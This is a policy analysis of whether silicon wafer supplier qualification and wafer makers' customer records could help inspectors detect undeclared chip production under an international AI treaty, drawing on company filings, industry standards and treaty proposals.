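# Wafer supplier qualification and customer records as a way to monitor a chip treaty

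## What are silicon wafers, and why would an AI treaty look at who buys them?

A silicon wafer is a thin, polished disc of very pure silicon on which factories build computer chips. The processors and memory chips that run large AI systems are made on wafers 300 millimetres across. Chip factories, known as fabs, buy their wafers from a few specialist companies, mostly in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea.

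Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling the chips it depends on. Such an agreement would need an international inspectorate to check that states comply. One of its harder jobs would be finding undeclared production, where a state makes chips without reporting them. A fab needs wafers to make chips, so wafer makers' order books might contain traces of undeclared production. Whether inspectors could find those traces would depend on how fabs choose their suppliers and on what the suppliers are legally allowed, and willing, to disclose.

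### From crystal to chip

A wafer maker melts purified silicon, dips a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it out, so that the silicon freezes onto the seed as a single crystal. The maker saws this crystal into wafers, which are discs less than a millimetre thick, then grinds and polishes each one until it is extremely flat, and cleans it. For some orders, the maker also grows a thin layer of crystal on the polished face to make an epitaxial wafer.

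AI hardware uses both epitaxial and polished wafers. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, reported that AI drove strong demand in 2025 for epitaxial wafers in logic chips, which do the calculating, and for polished wafers in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside them. An inspector who knew which kind a fab had ordered could make only a weak guess at what the wafers were for, because many non-AI chips need the same kinds.

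The industry calls a wafer "prime" if it is good enough for making chips to sell. Fabs also buy lower-grade wafers to test and adjust their equipment, and these never become products.

Inside the fab, a prime wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months. Machines coat it with a film, project a circuit pattern onto it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and add impurities that change how the silicon conducts, then repeat the process for the next layer. The transistors form in the crystal itself, so a fab cannot leave the wafer out or use ordinary silicon in its place. At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. Each wafer that enters this process is one wafer start, and the industry measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month.

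SEMI calls silicon wafers the building material of "the majority of semiconductors". Some power and radio devices use other crystals, such as silicon carbide or gallium arsenide, but today's AI chips need silicon. 이 (2026) points out to South Korean investors, in *칩은 바뀌어도 원판은 안 바뀐다* ("the chips change but the disc does not"), that the AI processors Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures start on the same kind of 300 mm wafer as the memory that SK hynix stacks.

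A worrying number of AI chips can be made from relatively few wafers. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and a large AI processor die takes up about 800. About 65 dies fit on one wafer, since some area is lost at the round edge. If half of those work, 100,000 processors need about 3,100 wafers, plus those for the memory.

### The makers and the size of the market

Five companies dominate the silicon wafer business: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK siltron in South Korea. Shin-Etsu, part of the chemical company of the same name, is the largest, with an estimated share of about a third of the market. A system for reporting wafer sales would therefore have to work under at least four sets of national laws.

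Chinese companies are the main complication. Hsiao (2026), in *China's silicon wafer makers report profit gains of varying quality*, found an uneven recovery among seven Chinese wafer producers in their results for the first half of 2026. Several that make semiconductor-grade wafers had moved from loss to reported profit, though how much of the profit came from their core business rather than one-off items varied widely. (Two of the seven make wafers for solar panels, a separate market with its own slump.) These profits suggest that China has a domestic industry that could survive commercially, and whose sales would stay out of sight under any agreement that China did not join. They do not show that a leading-edge fab would accept the companies' wafers.

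SEMI measures the whole market by area. Makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, 5.8 percent more than the year before, while their revenue fell 1.2 percent to $11.4 billion. Shipments grew faster in 2026. Makers shipped 3,275 million square inches in the first quarter and 3,573 million in the second, according to a July release from SEMI (2026). They shipped 3,756 million in the third, 13.4 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to a November release from SEMI (2026).

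A 300 mm wafer covers about 110 square inches, so the 2025 total, which includes many smaller wafers, is equivalent to roughly 118 million 300 mm wafers at an average of a little under $100 each. The 3,100 wafers in the example above would be less than 0.003 percent of that total. Even a whole fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month would use only about 240,000 a year, or 0.2 percent. Ordinary quarterly swings are many times larger and have many causes. SEMI attributes part of the growth in 2026 to power devices, photonics and industrial demand, and notes that bonding and advanced packaging also use 300 mm polished wafers.

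So inspectors could not find a hidden fab from published totals. They would need each wafer maker's customer records, which show who ordered what, how much, and where it was delivered.

Wafer makers may be reluctant to hand over such records when prices are weak, because they then have good reason to avoid upsetting a large customer. Wang (2026), in *SK Siltron to bring new 300mm wafer capacity online*, reported that capacity from the last round of expansion was still holding prices down, even as AI increased shipments. SK siltron was about to open another 300 mm plant in South Korea at the time.

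### What the verification proposals ask for

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the usual reasons: frontier AI requires computing power, and large clusters of machines are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Much of the detailed work concerns data centres. For instance, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which states install special verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly trusted data centre to run checks.

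That does not help with undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the point of manufacture, because covert data centres may be hard to detect while the chip supply chain is narrow. Wafers come one step earlier in that supply chain.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, goes that far back. An appendix sketches how inspectors could verify a state's account of its AI chips with methods adapted from nuclear arms control, and it separates three ways of producing chips in secret:

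- A declared fab reports its machines truthfully but understates how many chips it makes. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines, watch the gates for undeclared shipments, and check the fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of materials.
- A declared fab contains machines that it has not declared. Inspectors could search for them, check the layout of the building for secret rooms, and again go through the fab's purchases.
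- The whole fab is secret. States could look for signs of construction with satellites and other intelligence, ask for short-notice inspections of suspect sites, and monitor the *sales* of companies that supply fabs.

In the first two cases, Baker has inspectors look at the buyer. In the third, there is no declared buyer, so they can look only at the supplier. Baker refers throughout to "chip manufacturing materials" and does not single out wafers. The appendix is meant to show that reliable verification could rest mainly on methods with successful precedents, and Baker states that it is not a policy suggestion.

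A later group of proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", and production would halt wherever tracking was not feasible. Wafers would count as a key input, but the notes to the article recommend starting with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), logic dies, packaging and testing, and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

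Only one company, ASML, makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and two or three dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wafers come from at least five large makers and go into nearly every kind of chip, so a wafer sale is weaker evidence of AI chip production than the sale of an EUV machine. But wafers are better to watch in one respect, because a fab has to keep buying them for as long as it runs, even if it already owns its machines and can go years without another large purchase.

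One proposal, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, lists silicon wafers as an example of a material input to which governments could restrict access. It rates the technical readiness of controls on equipment and materials as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. The paper proposes denying wafers to certain buyers, but does not propose using wafer makers' records to count what a permitted buyer receives.

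*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* comes closer to proposing a system of records. It sorts chip-making goods into tiers, and the second tier covers consumables such as the masks that carry circuit patterns in EUV machines. Companies that handle the listed goods would file mandatory declarations and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers. Inspectors would audit the supply chain and visit both suppliers and fabs. Such a scheme could include wafer makers without much redesign.

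The wider literature has not taken up this idea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, not including that of Barnett and colleagues, into categories. Six of the eight would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would control exports of fab equipment. The paper's tables have no category for wafers or other materials. It also considers only technical feasibility and sets aside "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions", which account for most of the difficulty with customer records. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) does address the industry's secrecy, and argues that neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing could help to overcome it. But it deals with whether someone has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, not with how many chips a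 fab has made.

No treaty of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Their treaty would also have to include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. They suggest a side arrangement like the one through which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections. The same arrangement would have to cover GlobalWafers.

### Two claims to test

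If a fab is in the country under inspection and its wafer maker is in another, the inspected state cannot easily alter the maker's records, as it could the fab's own books. For those records to work as a check, two separate claims must be true.

Before a fab uses a wafer in production, it spends months testing and approving that specific wafer from that specific supplier and plant, a process called qualification. If qualification is as slow as the industry suggests, a fab cannot quickly switch away from a supplier that reports to inspectors, and the switch would itself be a warning sign. A new fab would likewise have to approach a wafer maker well before it produced anything.

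The second claim, about law and business, is that wafer makers could and would tell an inspectorate how much each customer buys. These figures are commercial secrets, and the makers depend on these customers for their revenue.

Either claim could fail without the other. If qualification is slow but the wafer makers don't report, only the fab and its suppliers will get the warning. If the makers do report but fabs can switch easily because they keep several approved suppliers for the same wafer, inspectors could still add up a fab's deliveries and compare the total with its declared output, as long as every one of those suppliers reports. This suggests that reporting matters more than slow qualification, although slow qualification is what makes wafers seem special.

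The source of the undeclared chips also matters. Suppose a declared fab reports 40,000 wafer starts a month but runs 44,000. It orders the extra 4,000 wafers from a supplier it approved years ago, for delivery to the usual address. This requires no new qualification, so the first claim doesn't help inspectors. They would need the wafer maker's sales volumes, and they would have to distinguish a 10% gap from test wafers, scrap and normal changes in stock. The wafer maker's records would look the same if the declared fab were running undeclared machines, which is Baker's second case.

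Slow qualification might help expose a secret fab. The fab starts with no approved supplier, so its engineers have to obtain and test samples, and a wafer maker could notice an unfamiliar customer or a new delivery address. The obvious way for the state to avoid this is to order through a declared fab and then move the wafers to the secret one. The maker would then see only extra orders from a known customer.

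Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants required are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, the more pressing risk for now is extra output at declared fabs, where the slow process of qualifying wafer suppliers helps inspectors least.

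## How does a fab qualify a wafer supplier, and how long does it take?

Before a fab relies on new wafers, it makes chips on a small number of them and compares these with chips made on wafers it already trusts. Measuring the new wafers isn't enough, because two wafers can meet the same specification and still behave differently after hundreds of process steps. Repeated heating can turn tiny flaws in the crystal into defects that ruin transistors, and by the time the damage appears, the fab may have months of production on wafers of the same kind.

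Fabs keep most of the details private. Nair and Chin (2019), in *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication*, note that outsiders often know little about how the industry performs qualification. Their paper covers changes to a fab's own process, which must meet both industry standards and the fab's internal specifications. A change of wafer raises the same concern, that something upstream will damage the chips without being noticed. The order and depth of the steps vary from fab to fab, but the usual sequence is as follows.

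### From specification to full release

The fab and the wafer maker first agree on a specification, which sets the wafer's thickness, flatness, electrical resistance and oxygen content, and the number of particles allowed on its surface. For an epitaxial wafer, it also covers the extra layer of crystal. The industry's standard form for this is the Silicon Wafer Specification Form, which has its own section in a history of wafer standards from NIST, the US standards institute.

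The agreement can cover how the wafer is made. Siltronic's specifications define production processes as well as the wafer's properties, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A large maker has many specifications to track. SunEdison Semiconductor, a wafer maker that GlobalWafers bought in 2016, had about 1,965 products at the end of 2015, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to US regulators.

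Next, the wafer maker sends samples, typically a few boxes of up to 25 wafers each. Its engineers stay closely involved. SunEdison Semiconductor employed more than 30 field engineers, who worked with customers and led the qualification of new products. At Siltronic, each key account has a team from sales, process technology, quality management and logistics. A qualification is therefore hard to hide from the supplier, though the supplier may not know which chips the fab intends to make.

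When the samples arrive, the fab checks them for particles, traces of metal, and errors in shape or resistance, and compares the results with the enclosed certificate. This takes days or weeks, and the fab has spent very little on a wafer that fails at this stage.

The test lots come next, and they take much longer. A lot is a group of wafers, usually 25, that moves through the fab together. Engineers combine wafers from the new supplier and the existing one in the same lot and run it through the normal process. Both kinds pass through the same machines in the same weeks, so any consistent difference at the end probably comes from the wafer. An advanced chip spends about three months in the fab, so the final results can't come sooner than that.

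The engineers then compare yield, the share of dies that work, but yield also varies by chance. In the earlier example of a wafer with 65 large AI processors, half of which work, chance alone would move the yield of otherwise identical wafers by about 6 percentage points (the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 65), or 0.062). If a lot contains 12 new wafers and 13 old ones, the difference between the two average yields has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The fab could not reliably distinguish a real loss of less than about 5 points from chance.

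A much smaller loss would still matter. In a fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month, losing one percentage point of yield means 13,000 fewer processors a month. To detect that loss, the fab would need roughly 300 wafers of each kind, and more in practice because defects tend to cluster. This is one reason fabs run several lots and keep comparing after they start using the new wafer for products.

Some chips work at first but fail early, so the fab also tests reliability. Wafer World's *The Process of Qualifying a New Product or New Process for Wafer*, a vendor's blog post about gallium arsenide wafers, describes an approach that also applies to silicon. Engineers list the ways a change could make chips fail, put samples under stress that speeds up those failures, and check whether the samples still work. A common stress test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks,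 and adding staff would not shorten it.

While the lots are running, the fab's quality staff may audit the wafer maker's plant. They check how the plant controls contamination, how it traces a wafer back to its crystal, and how it would warn customers of a change. An existing supplier may get a lighter audit than a new one.

If the results are good, the fab releases the wafer for a small share of production. For a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, a trial of 300 would be only 1.5 percent of one month's starts, but the fab would wait another three months for the yield figures. If nothing goes wrong, it approves the wafer for full use, and its purchasing staff can order it like any other.

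### Why approval covers one product from one plant

A wafer maker needs new approval to supply a different product or to use a different plant. SunEdison Semiconductor told investors that customers generally insisted on qualifying each plant that made their wafers, for each specific product.

Pulling speed, temperature and furnace design affect how much oxygen a growing silicon crystal absorbs and where tiny voids form, and later polishing cannot undo this. Two plants that follow the same recipe on different furnaces may therefore produce slightly different crystals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, describes crystal growth as the stage that first defines the parameters of the final chip (*SIA Comments Polysilicon Section 232 Investigation*, 2025).

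The wafer maker Siltronic runs standardised processes on largely identical machinery at its 300 mm plants, partly to simplify qualification for its customers. This probably shortens qualification, but customers still had to qualify Siltronic's newest plant.

Making a wafer can involve more than one plant. METI's *供給確保計画の概要* (2026) ("outline of the supply security plan"), from Japan's industry ministry, covers a subsidised project by SUMCO to make more high-precision 300 mm wafers. Under the plan, crystal growth starts at Yonezawa in January 2028 and at Kubara in November 2030, and wafer processing starts at Kubara and a third plant, Nagahama, in March 2031. If a crystal grown at one site is processed at another, a careful customer would want to approve that combination of sites.

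Even a new source of raw material can require more tests. SunEdison Semiconductor had bought most of its polysilicon, the purified silicon that goes into the furnace, from a plant in Texas. When that plant closed, the company built up a stock of the old material and began customer qualifications for polysilicon from a joint venture. Its customers still had the same wafer maker, and possibly the same wafer plant, so requalification can result from an ordinary change two steps up the supply chain.

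Approval for one product is also weak evidence that a supplier will be approved for another. A memory fab's polished wafer and a logic fab's epitaxial wafer have different specifications and can fail in different ways. The Chinese company 神工股份 supplies silicon parts for chipmaking equipment to customers that include the memory maker Yangtze Memory, and it has been trying to enter the market for 200 mm wafers. In *关于上海证券交易所《关于对锦州神工半导体股份有限公司2023年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函》的回复公告* (2024), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, the company named TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, only as target customers for those wafers. It warned that its existing customers did not overlap with the ones it hoped to win.

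A wafer maker's claims about its customers may not show what those customers have approved. 上海超硅's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the draft prospectus of a Chinese maker of 200 mm and 300 mm wafers, opens with the claim that the world's leading chipmakers think highly of its products. That could mean full approval for advanced logic chips or steady sales of test wafers. An inspector would need to know which product was sold, which plant made it and which fab received it to tell the difference.

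Qualification depends on the receiving fab because every fab processes wafers slightly differently. Differences in furnace temperatures or the order of steps can bring out flaws in one fab that never appear in another. But if a company copies its machines and process from one fab to the next, the second can reuse much of the first one's qualification evidence. A secret fab that copied a declared one could do the same, so qualification would not necessarily delay a new site by the usual months.

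### How long it takes

SunEdison Semiconductor gave the clearest figure, saying that customers typically took three to six months to qualify one of its plants for a specific product, and sometimes up to a year. The company had good reason to be frank, because it gave the figure in its required risk disclosures to investors to explain why it might not be able to move production quickly if a plant stopped working.

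Siltronic's new 300 mm plant in Singapore is a more recent case, though the company gave dates for events and did not say how long qualification took. Evertiq's *Siltronic produces its first wafers at new Singapore fab* reported that the plant's first output was test wafers. The plant began operating at the start of 2024. In a call with investors that summer, Siltronic said customer qualifications were its major focus for the year and that it expected to start depreciating the plant in the fourth quarter. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads a plant's cost over its working life, and it starts once the plant is ready for its intended use.

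Depreciation began in August 2025, eight to ten months later than planned. Siltronic (2025) reported in a press release that it had completed important customer qualifications in the first half of that year. Management told investors that these included prime wafers and had cleared the way for depreciation to begin, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm (2025). The qualifications were therefore completed between 12 and 18 months after operations started.

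| Source | Period | Wafer type | What is counted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunEdison Semiconductor | 2015 | The company's products in general, 150 to 300 mm | A customer qualifying one plant for one product, typical case | 3 to 6 months (stated) |
| SunEdison Semiconductor | 2015 | Certain products | The same, longest case | Up to 1 year (stated) |
| SunEdison Semiconductor | 2015 to 2016 | 200 mm | Closing a plant in Malaysia and moving its work to Italy and elsewhere | About 17 months (planned, from announcement to end of 2016) |
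| Siltronic | 2024 to 2025 | 300 mm, including prime wafers | Start of a new plant to completion of important qualifications by several customers | 12 to 18 months (worked out from dates) |

Only the first two rows measure qualification itself. The plan for the Malaysian plant also allowed for winding down a site with about 650 employees, and SunEdison Semiconductor did not state how much of the time was for customers' tests. Siltronic's interval covers many customers and products, as well as getting a new plant to run well. Demand was also weak, and a chipmaker with plenty of wafers in stock has little reason to hurry through tests of a new source. Siltronic slowed the plant's expansion because customers were buying less than it had expected.

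Adding up the steps gives a rough check on these figures. For an advanced chip, a test lot takes about three months, packaging and testing take a few weeks, and a 1,000-hour stress test takes another six weeks, so one pass without problems takes around five months. If the first lots reveal a problem and the wafer maker has to adjust its process, a second pass brings the total close to a year. SunEdison Semiconductor's range fits these estimates well. Its lower end of three months is plausible for simpler chips, which spend less time in the fab, or when the customer already knows the product well and needs fewer tests.

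That range may be too short for the chips that matter most to an AI treaty. It is a decade old and covers everything from power devices to processors, while today's AI chips spend longer in the fab than most. SunEdison Semiconductor had also worked with each of its ten largest customers for more than ten years, so a new supplier would have to build trust that SunEdison already had. Six months to a year seems a reasonable working estimate for a new wafer at a leading-edge fab, and a completely new wafer maker could well need longer.

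Companies take this long to qualify a supplier because they want to protect their yield and reputation, but a fab can physically put an untested wafer straight into production. A state that wanted chips badly enough could skip the reliability tests, accept more scrap and start within weeks of the first delivery, though it would risk ruining a lot of expensive work. Inspectors should therefore not treat the normal timetable as a minimum.

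Fabs and suppliers can also move faster legitimately, for example by qualifying alternative sites in advance. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 disrupted its plant in Japan, SunEdison Semiconductor was able to shift production of 200 mm wafers quickly to other sites because customers had already qualified them or had begun to. The more often fabs keep such alternatives ready, the less they depend on any one source.

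### When a chipmaker must tell its own customers

A new wafer can matter to the companies that buy the chips, so chip suppliers send them a written warning, called a process change notice, about some changes. Under the general standard, J-STD-046 from the industry standards body JEDEC, suppliers should notify customers of major changes, meaning ones that could affect a part's form, fit, function or reliability. The supplier normally gives at least 90 days' notice before it ships the changed part. Customers have 30 days to acknowledge the notice, and not replying counts as accepting the change.

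The chipmaker makes the first judgement about whether a change is major. Moving a chip to a different fab clearly is. Adding a second source of wafers made to the same specification is less clear, because the test lots are meant to show that the chips come out the same. If the results are good, the chipmaker can argue that nothing relevant has changed and that it has nothing to announce, so the chip's buyers may get no notice of the new wafer source.

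Wafer makers also send notices to fabs. A wafer maker that moves a product to another plant or switches to a new polysilicon source has to tell its customers if it wants them to qualify the change. These notices are more useful for tracking wafers than the ones chip buyers receive, because they concern the wafer directly and the wafer maker keeps a copy.

Chips for cars face tougher rules. The Automotive Electronics Council, a group of car-parts makers and chip companies, publishes a chip qualification standard called AEC-Q100. It calls for requalification when a change could affect a chip's form, fit, function, quality or reliability, and it lists the stress tests for each kind of change. In a standard test of operating life, 77 chips from each of three production lots run hot for 1,000 hours, and none may fail. Car-industry customers usually expect to approve a change before they receive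 any affected parts, so a wafer change can take far longer for a car chip than for a phone chip from the same fab.

No comparable duty applies to AI accelerators, the processors that do the heavy calculation in data centres. AEC-Q100 covers them only if they go into vehicles, and J-STD-046 is voluntary and binds a company only if it has agreed to follow it, usually in a contract. Nvidia can require TSMC to report changes to materials, and cloud companies can ask the same of Nvidia. Large customers probably get some protection of this kind, but the contracts are private, so an outsider cannot tell whether a new wafer supplier would trigger a notice.

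High-bandwidth memory adds another set of customers. These firms test each version of the memory at length before putting it beside an expensive processor, so a memory maker would have a strong commercial incentive to tell them about any change that might affect it. This incentive does not create a duty to the public.

Change notices would help least in the case that matters most for a treaty, where a state makes undeclared chips for its own data centres. The only customer entitled to a notice would then be involved in hiding the chips.

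### The traces each step leaves

Qualification creates plenty of records, but nearly all of them are in private hands. The table sets out what each step normally leaves behind.

| Step | Trace | Who holds it | Could an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed specification | Specification form and a product number | Fab and wafer maker | No |
| Samples | Shipping papers, invoices, customs entries | Fab, wafer maker, carrier, customs | Customs officials could, but a sample looks like any small shipment |
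| Incoming measurement | Measurement data and the maker's certificate | Fab; the maker keeps the certificate | No |
| Test lots | Each lot's history in the fab's production database | Fab | No |
| Yield and reliability comparison | Test results and an engineering report | Fab; the maker may get a summary | No |
| Plant audit | Audit report, list of faults to fix, travel records | Fab and wafer maker | Rarely |
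| Small-volume release | Entry on the fab's list of approved wafers, first repeat orders | Fab; the maker sees the orders | No |
| Full release | Regular orders and deliveries | Fab, wafer maker, carrier, customs | Sometimes, if the maker mentions it to investors |

The wafer maker has some record of almost every qualification step except the test lots. Inspectors with access to those records could learn that a qualification was under way months before regular orders began, without entering the fab. They would learn little about the chips themselves, because the fab keeps the test results.

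A few signs are public. Readers of Siltronic's accounts could date the readiness of its Singapore plant to August 2025. However, investors learned only that numerous customers had approved products from the plant. Siltronic names Intel, Samsung and TSMC as its three largest customers of 2025, but does not say which of them had qualified wafers from Singapore, or for which fabs.

Subsidies also produce public records. METI's outline of the SUMCO project gives dates and planned monthly capacity: 125,000 wafers from the processing line at Kubara and 94,000 from the one at Nagahama. SUMCO will convert existing lines to make the new high-precision wafers. Customers will probably want to qualify the converted lines before buying, so an observer can guess roughly when samples will go out, but not who will receive them.

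Quality certificates show where a company works. A SUMCO certificate for 16949, the car industry's quality management standard, lists individual factories and offices, each with its own code. One is a sales and engineering office in Hillsboro, Oregon, where Intel has its main research fabs. The location suggests a connection to Intel, but it does not prove that Intel has approved a particular wafer.

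Stock exchanges sometimes press companies to disclose more. In 2026 the Shanghai exchange questioned National Silicon Industry Group, one of China's main makers of 300 mm wafers, about its losses, new customers, orders in hand and progress in getting products into customers' production. The company's published reply (上海硅产业集团, 2026) left out parts that it considered commercial secrets. It gave prices only as an index, in which the average for 300 mm wafers fell from 100 in 2024 to 91.17 in 2025. A company that will not publish its prices even under pressure to explain its losses is unlikely to volunteer a list of which fabs have approved which wafers.

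Wafer makers mark 300 mm wafers on the back with a small code that identifies the individual wafer and its supplier. The two-letter supplier codes come from a public list, SEMI's *AUX001-0626* (2026). An inspector inside a fab could read the marks on wafers in storage or between process steps and compare them with the suppliers the fab declared. The marks are usually gone once the fab has thinned the wafers and cut them into dies.

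The codes do not always identify a particular plant. GlobalWafers has separate codes for its Taiwanese company and its US unit, and two for its Taisil branch, partly because it has bought other businesses. Companies request codes as they need them. After spinning off SunEdison Semiconductor, the solar company SunEdison asked SEMI for its own code because the two were now separate organisations (SunEdison, 2015). An inspector who found an unfamiliar code could identify the company in minutes, but would need that company's records to find out which plant made the wafer and which fab ordered it.

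## How firmly does qualification tie a fab to its suppliers?

Qualification ties a fab to the suppliers it has already approved, and a large chipmaker usually has several. Adding a new wafer maker takes months of tests, but purchasing staff can decide on their own to shift orders from one approved maker to another, as long as the second has wafers to spare.

### Several approved sources

In the industry, multi-sourcing means keeping two or more qualified suppliers for the same wafer. TSMC lists five suppliers of raw wafers in its annual report for 2025, and states that it buys from multiple sources to secure enough wafers for volume production and to manage risk. Suppliers must pass "stringent quality certification procedures", and TSMC periodically audits their quality systems. It also reviews their quality, delivery, cost, sustainability and service, and uses the results in later purchasing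 decisions. Each supplier's share of TSMC's wafer purchases can therefore change routinely from one review to the next.

TSMC's annual report labels the suppliers "A Company" to "E Company" instead of naming them, and TSMC's labels can change from year to year. In a table of its largest suppliers of all kinds, the firm that received NT$18.2 billion in 2024 is Company B in the *2024 Annual Report* and Company A in the report for 2025.

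Some of the suppliers' names appear in other companies' statements. SunEdison Semiconductor, now part of GlobalWafers, made 14 percent of its 2015 sales to TSMC. Siltronic counts TSMC among its three largest customers, and SUMCO's chairman told investors that his company had won TSMC awards for 12 years running. Samsung and Intel also bought from SunEdison Semiconductor in 2015 and are now Siltronic's other two largest customers, so TSMC is probably typical of large chipmakers. Outsiders can work out roughly which companies supply which chipmakers, but not how many wafers they supply.

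A large chipmaker could move many wafer orders between suppliers it has already approved. TSMC puts the capacity of its four biggest 300 mm sites at more than 13 million wafers, apparently per year. If it shifted 5 percent of that from one approved supplier to another, the second would ship an extra 650,000 wafers a year, nearly three times what a fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month uses. The shift would need no new qualification as long as the second supplier was already approved for the same products at the same fabs.

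The company's five suppliers may not all be approved for every wafer, because each approval covers one product from one plant at one fab. The choice of supplier is probably narrowest for the most advanced logic chips. In SUMCO's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chairman Mayuki Hashimoto said SUMCO was strong in leading-edge wafers and its South Korean rival in polished ones. If one maker supplies a large part of a fab's leading-edge wafers, the other approved makers may not have the capacity to replace it.

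### When a plant stops

Production can move quickly in an emergency, as it did after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The disaster stopped Shin-Etsu's plant at Shirakawa and SunEdison Semiconductor's at Utsunomiya, which together made roughly a quarter of the world's wafers.

SunEdison Semiconductor, then called MEMC, could move its 200 mm production quickly because it had installed uniform tools and processes across its plants to make such transfers easier, and in many cases customers had already approved several plants for one product. A customer that started testing a replacement plant on the day of the earthquake would typically have waited until at least June.

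This is decent evidence that prior approval makes a quick move possible, but the company was describing its strengths to investors and gave no volumes. It claimed success only for 200 mm wafers, while AI chips use 300 mm ones. The wafers also came from the same maker throughout. A chipmaker whose supplier had no second plant would have had to ask a competing supplier for wafers while other chipmakers were doing the same.

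A move of this kind would barely show in the maker's sales figures, because the customer, product and quantity stay the same and only the plant of origin changes.

Makers take much longer over planned moves. SUMCO announced in February 2025 that it would move small-wafer production from Miyazaki to other plants in Japan and to Indonesia by the end of 2026, according to Evertiq's *SUMCO to end wafer production at Miyazaki plant amid market shifts* (2025). That gave customers almost two years to adjust. The difference from 2011 comes mostly from urgency and preparation, so for an inspector, the speed of a transfer is weak evidence of whether anything is wrong.

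### From loose orders to long-term agreements

Contracts can tie a fab to a supplier too, and the industry's contracts have become much tighter since 2015. SunEdison Semiconductor then sold mainly on purchase orders. Some customers had agreements of a year or less, which set prices and estimated quantities but generally no minimum. A customer could cut its orders at short notice and still keep the supplier on its approved list.

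Wafers then became scarce. By April 2017, wafer makers were advising chipmakers to sign long-term contracts, according to industry sources cited by DIGITIMES. The big change came with the pandemic chip shortage. In February 2022, SUMCO said it had orders for all its 300 mm output for the next five years, according to Bloomberg's *Key Supplier of Wafers for Chips Says It's Sold Out Through 2026* (2022). SUMCO was not taking such orders for 150 and 200 mm wafers.

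Hashimoto later explained why customers had been so keen. They had told SUMCO that the industry would fall short by about 800,000 wafers a month even if SUMCO made all its planned investments. Wafers make up only about 3 percent of a chipmaker's costs, but running out would stop its fabs, so a chipmaker would rather order too many than too few.

These long-term agreements last several years and fix volumes, prices or both. Shin-Etsu signed its current ones in 2020 and 2021, and the earliest end in late 2027, according to *Shin-Etsu Chemical Aktie*, an analysis on a German investor site. Most of SUMCO's agreements have fixed prices, but some for leading-edge wafers have prices that rise in steps. GlobalWafers earned more than half its revenue from long-term contracts in the first half of 2025, according to must-charts' *웨이퍼 3사(SUMCO, Shin-Etsu, GlobalWafers) LTA 만기 및 가격 협상 타임라인* ("timeline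 of contract expiry and price talks at three wafer makers", 2026), an anonymous Korean compilation of remarks from investor calls.

Some customers also pay in advance, which helps the wafer maker finance a new plant and gives the customer a strong reason to stay. Siltronic held €506.5 million in customer prepayments at the end of 2025, equal to 38 percent of the €1,346.7 million in sales it reported for the year (Siltronic, 2026). Three months later it held €482.5 million. Whether a customer that left early could recover its money depends on contract terms that the companies keep private.

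Wafer makers say little in public about penalties for customers who buy too little. Hashimoto described a milder remedy, in which the wafer maker extends the contract so that the customer takes the same wafers later.

### What happened when demand fell

Chip demand dropped soon after the customers signed. The table's levels are calculated from the yearly changes for the whole wafer market that Hashimoto gave investors in February 2026, as transcribed by Stock Alarm.

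| Year | 300 mm: change | 300 mm: level (2022 = 100) | 200 mm: change | 200 mm: level (2022 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −11% | 89 | −21% | 79 |
| 2024 | +2% | 91 | −13% | 69 |
| 2025 | +9% | 99 | −4% | 66 |

Long-term agreements may have helped 300 mm wafers hold up better than 200 mm wafers, for which SUMCO has few such agreements. But Hashimoto attributed the fall in 200 mm to some products moving permanently to 300 mm wafers and to Chinese companies taking business from the chipmakers that SUMCO supplies.

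At first, customers with 300 mm contracts kept buying as agreed, and unused wafers piled up. Semicon Alpha, an analyst's newsletter, attributes the buildup to strict agreements that obliged chipmakers to accept wafers they didn't need. Hashimoto, however, told investors that SUMCO could not force customers to take wafers they had no use for, though they had never blatantly ignored their commitments. They kept paying the agreed prices but postponed deliveries to a degree he called excessive.

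Both accounts can be true, since they fit different stages of the slump. According to remarks compiled by must-charts, SUMCO's finance chief, Shinichi Kubozoe, also said that the agreements had controlled prices well but volumes less well, partly because SUMCO had chosen to be flexible. A long-term agreement therefore gave a chipmaker a lasting reason to stay with its supplier, but was a poor guide to how many wafers the chipmaker would take in any given quarter.

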